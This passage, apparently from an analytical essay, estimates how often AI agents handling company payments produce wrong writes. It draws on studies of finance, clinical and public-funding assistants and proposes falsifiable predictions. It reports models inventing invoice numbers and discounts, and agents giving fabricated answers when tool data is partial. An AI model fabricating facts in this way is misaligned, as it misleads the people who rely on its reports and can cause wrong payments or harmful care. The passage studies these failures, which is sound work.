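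That is close to the forecast of 7 to 17, but it supports the forecast only weakly. Trustmi has a commercial interest in finding many errors and can't count the ones it missed. The figures also describe company payments in general, not payments by agents.

*Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026) describes a finance assistant that recommends actions such as which invoices to pay. Engineers and finance staff compared about 500 of its recommendations with the companies' accounting records. In early pilots, 36 to 43 contained at least one unsupported claim, such as an invented invoice number or discount. After the developers added a step that checked claims against the records, 4 or 5 in 500 contained one. This suggests a *k* of nearly 90% for the model's own mistakes. However, the developers improved other parts of the system at the same time and chose deployments partly for their well-organised data.

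The pilot rate equals 72 to 86 faulty recommendations per 1,000, far more than the 17 wrong payments that the formula predicts from bad data. If a firm connected such a model directly to its bank, invented facts might therefore cause more wrong payments than errors in its workbooks. But the review treated the accounting records as correct, so a recommendation that repeated a wrong amount from them would have passed. The study therefore doesn't measure how often bad records led to bad advice. The developers report that cleaning up these records took more work than the AI models did, because of problems such as duplicate suppliers and inconsistent dates and currencies.

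In health care, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 clinics in Kenya, where a model gave advice inside the medical record system in 2024. Physicians judged that the model had made a harmful recommendation in 115 encounters (7.8%). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final notes, so 42% did not. With a *k* of 42%, about 10 of the 17 wrong payments would remain. But clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all encounters, so they may have ignored some harmful advice without recognising it as harmful. The system also fully removed a risk from the clinicians' own notes in 118 encounters, so counting only its mistakes would misrepresent its effect.

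Public administration offers only indirect evidence. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) examined about 7,000 checks that a model had made on 200 applications and found that, on average, 76% needed no human intervention. That figure includes wrong results that a reviewer could recognise at once, such as a misplaced digit, so it isn't an accuracy rate. The model also only checked applications and didn't approve payments.

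### Predictions that could fail

If silent errors are the main danger, partial data should cause more wrong writes than outages do. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* found this pattern in answers: agents gave a made-up or wrong answer in 38.3% of runs with partial data, compared with 14.7% after timeouts and 13.9% after network errors.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) found no such gap. Agents passed 97.5% of episodes with partial responses, 98.75% with timeouts and 93.75% with rate limits (refusals because of too many requests). The experiment had 320 episodes. If the researchers divided them equally among the four conditions, agents failed two episodes with partial responses and one with timeouts, far too few to settle the question.

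Outages can also cause wrong writes when agents retry blindly, a problem that *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) studies. The prediction should therefore be only that partial data will cause more wrong amounts, while outages will cause more duplicate writes. It would be wrong if agents on the same payment tasks sent as many wrong amounts after timeouts as after incomplete tables.

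The formula also predicts that wrong writes will rise almost in proportion to the error rate in the files. Doubling *e* from 1% to 2% raises the forecast from 17 to 33. Agents might become more likely to question the data after they find a few mistakes in a workbook, which would raise *a* and flatten the increase.

When agents see only the two columns of the payment run, a stronger model should be no better than a weaker one at spotting the swapped amounts, because nothing in the columns shows which supplier should get which sum. Researchers could test this prediction by giving models many correct and swapped lists. If a model flags the swapped amounts more often than the correct ones, the prediction is wrong, and the supplier names must give some clue to the amounts. A model might have learned, for example, that paper suppliers usually send smaller bills than toolmakers.
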